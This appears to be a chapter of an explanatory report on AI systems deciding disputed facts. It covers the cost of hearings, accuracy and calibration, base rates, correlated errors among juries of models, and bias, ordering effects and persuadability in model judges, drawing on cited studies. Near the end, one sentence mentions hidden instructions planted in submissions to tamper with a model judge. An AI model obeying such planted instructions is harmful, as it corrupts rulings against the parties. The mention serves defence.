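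Kennedy (2026), in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters*, notes that $7.5 million of this was punitive damages, which he expects the newspaper to appeal. The *Times* called the error an honest mistake and said it had not lost an American libel case over one of its articles in more than 50 years. That record does not measure how often its anonymous sources are wrong, since few people harmed by an error can afford to sue.

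It was clear without a trial that Spears wasn't in the car. The remaining questions were whether the newspaper was at fault and how much harm it had done, and American civil procedure is well suited to answering them. Each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial. Under the federal rule quoted in D.C. Bar's *Tools for Truth Against Deposition Obstructionism*, a lawyer may tell a witness not to answer for only three reasons: to preserve a privilege, to enforce a limit set by the court, or to ask the court to intervene. Jurors can then learn how a source claimed to know something, whether an editor wanted a second source, and when the reporter contacted the subject, even if a privilege keeps the source's name secret.

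Objection had no power to compel any of this. It could have correctly ruled the sentence about Spears false within days, but the *Times* had corrected the sentence by then. The case supports D'Souza's complaint that courts are too slow, since Spears waited about three years for a verdict on an error the newspaper had admitted almost immediately. It also supports his view that an anonymous source can do serious damage. But a three-day ruling on a file of documents would not have established whether the reporters had been careless.

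### When a fuller hearing is worth its cost

Spending days in court on every disputed sentence would be excessive, so there has to be a way to decide how much procedure is enough. American courts use a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. He had been able to respond in writing, and he could have a full hearing later and receive the missed payments if he won. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing before his benefits stopped.

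The Court weighed how much the person stands to lose, how many errors the extra procedure would prevent, and what it would cost the government. Eldridge lost. Six years earlier, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. But disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, and the Court thought written medical reports usually settled the question without anybody having to judge whether a witness was lying.

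The test binds public authorities rather than private companies, but an operator can use the same reasoning. Suppose that an AI service makes 1,000 rulings and 10% are wrong. A hearing before a human costs $300 and would halve the errors. Hearings in every case would cost $300,000 and prevent 50 errors, so each error avoided would cost $6,000. In general,

cost per error avoided = cost of a hearing ÷ fall in the error rate

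which here is $300 ÷ 0.05. The hearing is worthwhile if a wrong ruling does more than $6,000 of harm on average. It would be for the roofing subcontractor with $40,000 at stake, and probably for a reporter who could lose work over a public verdict of falsehood. It wouldn't be for a tenant's $200 deposit.

Hearings cost much less per error prevented if the operator can tell which cases are doubtful. Suppose the jury of models splits in 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Hearings in those cases alone would cost $60,000 and prevent 35 errors, or about $1,700 per error prevented. The other 30 errors would be in cases where the models agreed, which would get no hearing. A person who faces a unanimous wrong verdict therefore needs some way to ask for one.

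Simpler steps should come first. If a $5 phone call in each case to check that the respondent has received the notice prevents 10 errors in 1,000 cases, each error avoided costs $500. The same reasoning suggests that Objection's 24-hour deadline was too short. Another week would have cost the company little, and complainants can usually wait. In Sackler's case, for example, the article was already five years old.

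All these calculations depend on the error rate, which is hard to measure. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often officials reversed a decision ranged from 3.3%, counting all denials of benefits, to 58.6%, counting only denials appealed at a late stage. An operator that counts only successful appeals will miss the respondents who never learned of the ruling or gave up.

Soon after the decision, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the test treats procedure only as a way to avoid mistakes and ignores the value of being treated with respect. Someone who shares Waldron's view would want at least a basic hearing even where it prevented no errors. An operator also has a reason to skew the calculation in its own favour, because it pays for the hearings while respondents suffer most of the harm. For Objection, a $300 hearing would have added 15% to D'Souza's lowest quoted fee of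 $2,000.

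## Accuracy and consistency: how often AI systems get disputed facts right

An operator can't tell how much procedure its AI system's rulings need without knowing how often they are wrong. Accuracy is the share of rulings that match the facts. Consistency means that the same case gets the same ruling when someone runs it again or describes it in different words. Calibration means that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of 100 rulings an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them are right.

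A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose 90% of challenged articles are true. A program that upholds every article without reading it will be 90% accurate and perfectly consistent, but it will never catch a false one. Calibration matters whenever a rule depends on a probability. Objection's 51% standard works as described only if about half of the statements its models rate as 51% likely to be false are in fact false. Checking this requires testing the models on cases with known answers.

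### Why disputed claims are harder than test questions

Developers usually report accuracy on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an answer key. A good benchmark question contains what the model needs to answer it, and experts agree on the answer. Disputed claims often lack both qualities. The evidence may be incomplete, like Objection's file on the Amazon warehouse story, or private, like the nurse's knowledge of the hospital records.

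A disputed fact may be too recent for anyone to have established the truth. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Grok sometimes confirmed the destruction and sometimes denied it, even within the same minute. An AI note writer on X gave the wrong date for footage of the 2025 "No Kings" protests in the United States, though the Columbia Journalism Review reports that it eventually posted a correction.

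ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviewed a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. The replies varied in accuracy, and some of the accurate ones cited professional fact-checkers. When a chatbot finds a finished fact-check, it only has to repeat it, but most people ask about a rumour in its first hours, before a fact-check exists.

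People can also dispute the wording. CNN and Objection could have agreed on exactly what Joe Rogan said about ivermectin and still disagreed about whether "horse dewormer" was a fair description. Such questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers usually compare a model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers also disagree with each other, so the score measures agreement with experts rather than truth.

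### Fact-checking on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the first large study of chatbots as public fact-checkers. It covers about 1.67 million English-language requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements.

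The researchers compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. That 64.0% is a fairer comparison for Grok than a benchmark score of 95%, and Grok falls 9.5 points short of it.

Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through the developer API did better than the bot on X. The API versions' agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. The bot's weaker result may therefore come partly from how X had set it up, such as its instructions or how long it could search. An operator therefore can't rely on a developer's accuracy figures and has to test its own product, including the system prompt.

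These errors matter because people believe the answers. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the same researchers found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies, and on the whole made those beliefs more accurate.

For most posts, the realistic alternative to Grok is no check. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. Of these posts, 84.4% never received any Community Note, and only 968 displayed one when the researchers collected their data. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. An answer of middling accuracy within a minute may well do more good than an excellent one the next day, provided readers treat the quick answer as an opinion.

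AI-written notes have also had some success. The first field test of an AI note writer on X ran for three months. In the abstract, quoted on the website Human Progress, the researchers conclude that language models show "promising capabilities" for checking contested claims. Human raters must approve a note on X before readers see it, but Grok's replies don't need that approval.

### Deciding legal cases

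In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial, which 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

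In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges, and asked the audience whether they would want law students on the bench. When a rule is a loose standard such as "reasonable care", a judge who decides differently from the others may be using discretion properly rather than making an error.

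A contractor with an unpaid invoice, though, would welcome a decision-maker who applies the contract as written and ignores which party is more likeable. The more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied the facts. The experiments show that models can apply rules to agreed facts, but most of the disputes covered here are about what the facts are. A model could make no errors on choice of law and still misjudge whether a roof leaked because of bad workmanship or a later storm.

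Models also do worse when they have to write an answer than when they choose one from a list. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions checked by legal experts. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. On questions requiring a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the others were either the wrong provision or did not exist.

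The models that gave the most relevant answers also tended to be the least correct, so a reader could not treat a focused, fluent answer as a sign of accuracy. Manrique and colleagues had the models answer from memory, without internet access, and an operator could probably do better by putting the relevant law in the file. But a multiple-choice score is the wrong measure to advertise for a product that writes rulings.

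### Forecasting and calibration

Some of the best evidence in AI's favour comes from forecasting, where the available information is partial and recent and no one can look up the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks people and AI systems for the probability of future events and scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. A forecaster who is always certain loses many points when wrong, so a good score requires calibration as well as knowledge.

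In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won it, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

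This is strong evidence that current systems can weigh incomplete public information about as well as experts can. A tribunal's task is different because the parties often disagree about what the claim means, whereas forecasting questions have carefully written criteria for what counts as a yes. Parties may also submit documents selected to mislead the system, which doesn't happen in a forecasting contest. An operator could still borrow the method by recording its models' probabilities in every case and publishing how often the verdicts held up when decisive evidence later appeared.

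### Whether the same case gets the same verdict

If randomness in a model's output means it finds an article false in only 70% of runs, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Operators can reduce the randomness, but this doesn't always make the answers consistent. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions drawn from US appeals in which one judge had dissented. Even with the randomness setting at zero, each model sometimes favoured a different party when given the same text again. The cases were chosen to be difficult, and newer models have since replaced all three.

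An operator can also run the case many times and take the majority verdict. With the model that returns "false" 70% of the time, the majority of 21 runs will be "false" about 97% of the time. This makes the verdict repeatable, but not necessarily right. If the model returns the wrong answer more often than the right one on that file, more runs make the wrong verdict more likely. The operator also has to fix the number of runs in advance, or an interested party could keep adding runs until it got the result it wanted.

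Rewording a legal question can change an AI model's answer. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi gave models five legal questions, each in 2,000 different wordings. Choi found the answers unreliable across wordings, in ways that differed from model to model. In their own experiments, Purushothama and colleagues asked models how an ordinary speaker would apply a legal text to a set of facts. Subtle changes to the prompt shifted the answers, and even the best models predicted native speakers' answers only weakly.

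Some apparent instability comes from how researchers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found much less variation between prompts when a language model graded the answers by their meaning. Stricter marking methods can count a correct answer as wrong because it uses a synonym. The finding is good news for people who ask a model ordinary questions, but less reassuring for a tribunal with only three possible verdicts, because a change from "true" to "false" is a real change for the reporter under any marking method.

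*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would prefer the same answer when asked to compare a pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The top performers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Human judges did no better, contradicting themselves on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Having a model write its own criteria first reduced its contradictions by 16.1%.

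An AI system's scores can also conflict with its own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, score answers individually and compare them in pairs. The two methods gave conflicting results in 23.3% of cases. Scoring on a finer scale and using the model's probabilities, instead of only its top choice, cut this to 14.9%. A tribunal could have the same problem if it sometimes asked an AI system "how credible is the tenant, from 1 to 5?" and sometimes "who is more credible, the tenant or the landlord?"

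Newer systems are far more reliable, but scores based on a single try still overstate their reliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every repeated try. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the top model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%.

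Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one recent model had failed, so it overstates how often models fail easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. This weakness would matter little in a construction case based on contracts and emails, but it would matter in a deposit dispute that depends on whether a photograph shows a stain or a shadow.

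### How many "false" verdicts are correct

A high accuracy figure can mislead someone who has just lost a case. Suppose people challenge 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a tribunal rules correctly on 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. It will rule that 180 claims are false, but 90 of those will be true.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tribunal rules it false | 90 | 90 | 180 |
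| Tribunal rules it true | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tribunal correctly rules 90 of the 100 false claims false, but it also wrongly rules 90 of the 900 true claims false. Half of its 180 "false" verdicts are therefore wrong, so a reporter whose article receives one has an even chance of having been right, even though the operator can honestly advertise 90% accuracy.

The share of claims that are false before anyone rules on them is called the base rate. If *a* is the tribunal's accuracy and *b* is the base rate, then

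share of "false" verdicts that are correct = ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If half the claims brought to an AI tribunal were false, and it ruled correctly on 90% of both true and false claims, nine in ten of its "false" verdicts would be correct. If only 10% of the claims were false, the tribunal would need to be right almost 99% of the time for its "false" verdicts to be as reliable. The rules that decide which cases it hears can therefore matter as much as the model.

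Nobody knows what share of paid complaints about journalism are valid. A high fee might discourage people with weak cases, or it might only discourage people without much money. The posts that users asked Grok about offer a rough comparison. *Fact-check?* found that 27.3% of all the Community Notes written on them confirmed the post. X's formula excludes such notes from display. Contributors choose which posts to write about, so this isn't an estimate of how many posts were true, but it shows that people often question claims that others find to be correct.

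An operator can reduce wrongful "false" verdicts by requiring stronger evidence for them and answering "insufficient evidence" more often. Suppose the tribunal in the table adopts a stricter standard and finds only 70 of the 100 false claims, but wrongly labels only 9 of the 900 true ones as false. It would then issue 79 "false" verdicts, and 89% of them would be correct. It would also miss 20 more false claims than before, which may be acceptable where a "false" verdict damages a named person. A 51% standard would catch more false claims than a stricter one, but would also wrongly label more true claims as false.

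### Juries of models

Objection used five models instead of one, which should help if they make different mistakes. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each member of a group is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows. Suppose that five models are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the probability of this is

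(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Now suppose that in half of all cases the five models always share one verdict, perhaps because they all relied on the same misleading document. In those cases the jury is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model. Its overall accuracy is (0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 0.94), or 87%, so its advantage over a single model falls by half, from 14 percentage points to 7.

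The effect on unanimous verdicts is worse. Five models that agree are right 99.9% of the time if their errors are independent, but only about 85% of the time with the shared verdicts. A reporter and her readers will naturally think a five-to-none verdict against her is beyond doubt.

Researchers measure this with the correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if one model's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same cases. In the example with shared verdicts it is 0.5. For *n* models with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that carry the same amount of information:

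effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, whose developers are three of the five that reportedly supplied Objection's jury. Each model correctly picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

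Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli took the correct answer to be the one most of 100 people had chosen, and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so the test is closer to judging contested claims than most benchmarks are. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right only 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Unanimous answers were more reliable, but only 90.9% of them were right.

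| Jury and task | Average model right | Majority right | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models, whether one sentence follows from another (Kohli) | 68% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| The same three models on a second set of answers, about safety (Hossain and colleagues) | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
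| Six leading and five smaller models, choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

On the safety questions, the jury of three did worse than its average member. Adding weaker models to a jury increased the number of effective votes, because their mistakes had little in common with those of the leading models. But the mixed jury of 11 was slightly less accurate than the three leading models together, so an operator shouldn't choose a jury for its diversity alone.

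Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared hundreds of models, found that more accurate ones tend to share more of their errors. In one case, models from Google and a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

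The cause is uncertain. Models learn from many of the same documents, and developers train them in similar ways. Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good model look wrong on the same question. When models are 92% accurate, so few errors remain that such mistakes could account for a noticeable part of the correlation.

Even so, jurors' errors are probably more correlated in a real tribunal than in these experiments. The researchers gave every model a complete question, whereas all five members of Objection's jury would see the same file from the investigator. If that file omits the original report, none of them will see it, and no formula for combining their votes can recover it. Juries do have some value, since Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. But an operator that wants an independent second opinion would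 do better to have someone else collect the evidence again.

Errors can also repeat from one case to the next. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their programming exercises and graded them without prior human review. Students filed 23 appeals, 13 of which came from a single recurring error that staff then corrected for every affected student. Human examiners would probably have made more varied mistakes, which are harder to find and have to be fixed one at a time. But an AI tribunal's repeated errors can be fixed all at once only if somebody notices the pattern, and until then it makes the same mistake in every similar case.

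## Impartiality and model bias

When an AI tribunal repeats an error in every similar case, it does the most harm if the error always hurts the same kind of party. A decision-maker is impartial if it does not lean toward any party, source or viewpoint. Impartiality differs from accuracy, because a decision-maker can make many errors without favouring anyone. Suppose two models each decide 1,000 deposit disputes, and the tenant is in the right in half of them. Each model gets 100 cases wrong, so both are 90% accurate. The first makes 50 errors against tenants and 50 against landlords, while the second makes 90 against tenants and 10 against landlords. A tenant who is in the right has a 10% chance of losing before the first model and an 18% chance before the second.

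Impartiality also differs from independence, which is freedom from pressure by anyone with a stake in the result. A judge with life tenure whom nobody can bribe or threaten may still distrust tenants, and a model that landlords pay for might still treat both sides evenly.

Researchers usually test a model for bias by changing one detail that shouldn't matter, such as a party's name, and checking whether the decision changes. They do this because uneven results don't prove bias. If landlords lose 70% of their cases, they may have been in the wrong in 70% of them.

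### Traits of the parties and features of the procedure

A language model learns partly from records of people's decisions, so it can learn their prejudices along with their rules. It may also learn correlations that don't come from prejudice. For example, higher courts in China hear more serious crimes, so a model may associate a higher court with a longer sentence and give a longer sentence there even when the facts are the same.

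*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models for both effects. The researchers changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions, and had the models give each defendant a sentence in months. Some details concerned people, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth. Others concerned procedure, such as the level of the court or whether it broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases in which the detail was legally relevant, such as the defendant's job in a bribery case.

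The researchers tested 96 values per model, so at a 10% significance threshold about ten would look like biases by chance. They therefore checked whether each model had more apparent biases than chance could explain. With randomness at its lowest setting, 14 of 15 models did. On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases. Personal traits had the strongest effects, but the level of the court was also among the details that showed the most bias.

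These biases tended to match those that earlier studies had found in human courts. Where a defendant's sex or registered residence made a difference, the models were generally more lenient to women and harsher to people registered as rural residents. Similar gaps exist in US federal courts, where the US Sentencing Commission estimated in 2023 that Black men received sentences about 13% longer than white men in comparable cases, and women received sentences about 29% shorter than men.

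Models whose sentences came closer to the courts' actual sentences were also more biased, as one would expect if they were copying the courts. But none copied the courts well, since their sentences were off by more than five years on average. Newer models were no fairer than older ones, although Hu and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized models that don't reason before answering. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that a current leading model has these biases, but they are a good reason to test one.

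Private tribunals also supply their models with procedural details. Research that Hu and colleagues cite suggests that human judges may see people without a lawyer as less competent. Objection put on the record that a journalist "chose not to participate". Such a note could affect a model in a similar way. An operator can remove this risk by leaving such notes out of the file.

### Political and national slant

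A model can show political bias by treating sides unequally, even if it doesn't openly support one. It might call one country's military action a "security operation" and the same action by another country an "invasion". In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for this kind of unequal treatment.

Researchers wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime under international law against another, and ran each one twice, swapping the countries' roles the second time. The AI models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the two countries. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each pair of answers on five aspects, including wording, legal standards and who got the blame. It gave each aspect up to 3 points for unevenness, so a pair could score from 0 to 15.

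Two long answers always differ a little, so the researchers used invented countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as controls. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls. Average scores for countries in conflict or tension ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. The gap from the controls was smallest for Google's Gemma 4 31B, at 0.50 points, and largest for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, at 2.11.

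Much of the Qwen model's unevenness came from rejecting the scenario's premise for one country but not for the other, which happened in 22.3% of the country pairs in conflict or tension. Its scores were also higher when China was involved, as were those of a larger Qwen model. Gemma's scores were fairly even across all country pairs.

A model's national slant can affect a ruling on a disputed claim about a war far more than one on an unpaid invoice. The slant varies so much between models that an operator can affect the result just by choosing one. Abboud and colleagues ran their test with reasoning switched off or set to low. They included none of the leading commercial models, so an operator using one would have to run the test itself.

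### The name attached to a source

A tribunal can reasonably give more weight to a land registry than to an anonymous post. A source's name biases the ruling when it outweighs better evidence or affects a question it has no bearing on.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, so the named source was the only reason to prefer one. The models generally favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. This is a danger for any tribunal whose file contains several rewrites of one report, as Objection's file on the Amazon warehouse story did. A person can notice that the articles share an origin and count them once,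 so an operator could have somebody remove the duplicates before the model receives the file.

A speaker's identity can also change how a model responds to an opinion. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Germani and Spitale attributed political statements to "a person from China". In one example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% without a source to 0% with that label. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. Similarly, in a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless aphorisms when they thought a politician from their own party had said them.

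Labels saying who wrote a text affect some newer models' judgments less than people's. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. People who thought a human had written the comments rated the fallacious ones at 3.35 out of 5 for logic, while people who saw no label rated them at 2.40. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed nearly the same whatever the label.

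That stability may be partly an effect of averaging. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. The text of each document stayed the same, but its filename attributed it to Sergey, Chen, one of three AI systems or nobody. Each model marked every combination 152 times. The average effects were small, mostly 0.2 points or less, but the effects on single documents were often larger and in opposite directions. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for one document and 0.35 less for another, and the differences nearly cancelled out over all four. Someone with only one case before the tribunal could still be affected by a bias that disappears on average.

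### The order and length of submissions

One side's submission has to come first in the file, and in older and smaller models the order alone can decide which side wins. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each model was from picking the first and second of two answers equally often. The gap was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models have largely overcome this bias in cases where one answer is clearly better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam with the answer options reordered. Leading models changed 0.5% to 6.2% of their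 answers, and small models changed 25% to 30%.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models on hard legal cases, using appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. When they reversed the order of the two sides, the large commercial models, from late 2025 and early 2026, changed their decision in 11% to 18% of cases.

Some of these changes were due to chance. With no arguments to consider, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its lower reasoning setting gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so two runs of the same case would disagree at least 11% of the time. Reversing the order changed its decisions no more often than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher setting gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree in at most 6% of cases. It changed 18% of its decisions when the order was reversed, so the order probably did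 affect that model.

An irrelevant detail, such as the order in which the two sides are presented, has the most effect when their cases are nearly equal. Tribunals get many such cases, since people tend to settle the obvious ones. A 51% standard of proof makes the problem worse, because a slight bias can then change the verdict.

Earlier studies cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that models prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. In the appeal cases, where every submission had the same 300-word limit, the number of separate arguments affected models in different ways. The side with more arguments won 59% of the time before one version of Qwen3 8B, but only 43% before Gemini 3 Pro on its lower reasoning setting. A word limit limits any advantage from length, but a lawyer who knew which model would decide could still adjust the number of arguments to suit it. An opponent without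 a lawyer probably wouldn't know to do this.

### The skill of the advocate

A hearing is pointless if the judge can't be persuaded, but a judge who sides with whoever argues best isn't deciding on the merits. Suttle and Lillis therefore want a judge to be "persuadable, but not unduly so", and they designed an experiment to measure how persuadable models are.

The study used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so either side could reasonably have won. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 submissions in total, arguing both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges (different models, or the same model with different reasoning settings) then received the facts, the legal question and one submission from each side, always written by different advocates.

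Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so the strength of the cases should even out. If the judge were deciding on the merits alone, two advocates would each win about half the time. For any pair of advocates,

persuadability = difference in wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

This is 0 if they win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 if one always wins.

All 20 judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the two advocates were furthest apart in strength, which usually meant GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger one won between 63% and 91% of the time. With large commercial models as judges, that range was 66% to 79%, so a party with the weaker advocate could expect to win only 21% to 34% of these evenly balanced cases.

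A low score can also mean that the judge can't tell good arguments from bad. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score in the main test, but reversing the order of the submissions changed 58% of its decisions. Suttle and Lillis then gave each judge an argument only for the side it had previously decided against. GPT-5-nano changed its decision 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 19% for the large commercial models. The large models seem to have formed views of their own, while GPT-5-nano was closer to guessing.

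It matters whether the stronger advocates won through better legal points or better style. Legal points made some difference. When a model argued against itself and only one side had a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of submissions and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently did.

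Suttle and Lillis don't say how much persuadability is too much, which they consider a political question about how a justice system should treat people who argue badly. They also had no senior judges to compare with the models. Good lawyers affect outcomes in human courts too. Philadelphia used to assign one in five murder defendants to its public defenders and the rest to private lawyers appointed by the court. Anderson and Heaton found in 2012 that the public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19% and the expected time in prison by 24%. Those figures include the effect of better investigation and plea bargaining as well as persuasion in court. Rhetoric also sways lay people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. They found that devices such as padding and jargon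 moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

An AI tribunal could offer both parties the same model to draft their submissions, a remedy that courts lack. This would narrow the gap in skill between the parties without banning persuasive argument, as Objection did. It wouldn't help a party who gives the model a poor account of the facts.

The cheapest AI judges may be the worst for people who can't write like lawyers. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues found them to be 37 times cheaper than the language models of 2026. All eight that they tested were biased, each in three to eight of twelve tests. Emotional language, which a tenant about to lose her deposit may well use, had the largest effect. When the researchers rewrote the better of two answers to express an emotion such as anger or fear,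 a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

Operators also need to screen submissions for hidden instructions to the model, which are a form of tampering rather than advocacy.

### Whether a model's bias is easier to correct

Volokh defends AI judges partly because testers can give a program the same case twice, changing only a witness's race. This makes a model's bias easier to find than a person's, and possibly easier to fix. A judge who learns of her own prejudice may deny it or overcompensate, whereas an operator can correct a model's bias once for all later cases.

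*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes one way to correct model bias. It starts with a set of comparisons in which people have already chosen the better answer. A program then looks for groups of cases in which the model is systematically too confident or not confident enough, such as those where one answer is much longer than the other, and adjusts the model's confidence in those cases. The operator can name groups of concern, and the program can also find some on its own. On five benchmarks, this reduced the biases and made the model more accurate.

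The correction is only as fair as the people whose choices it uses. If they also distrusted tenants, the adjusted model would reproduce their distrust more closely.

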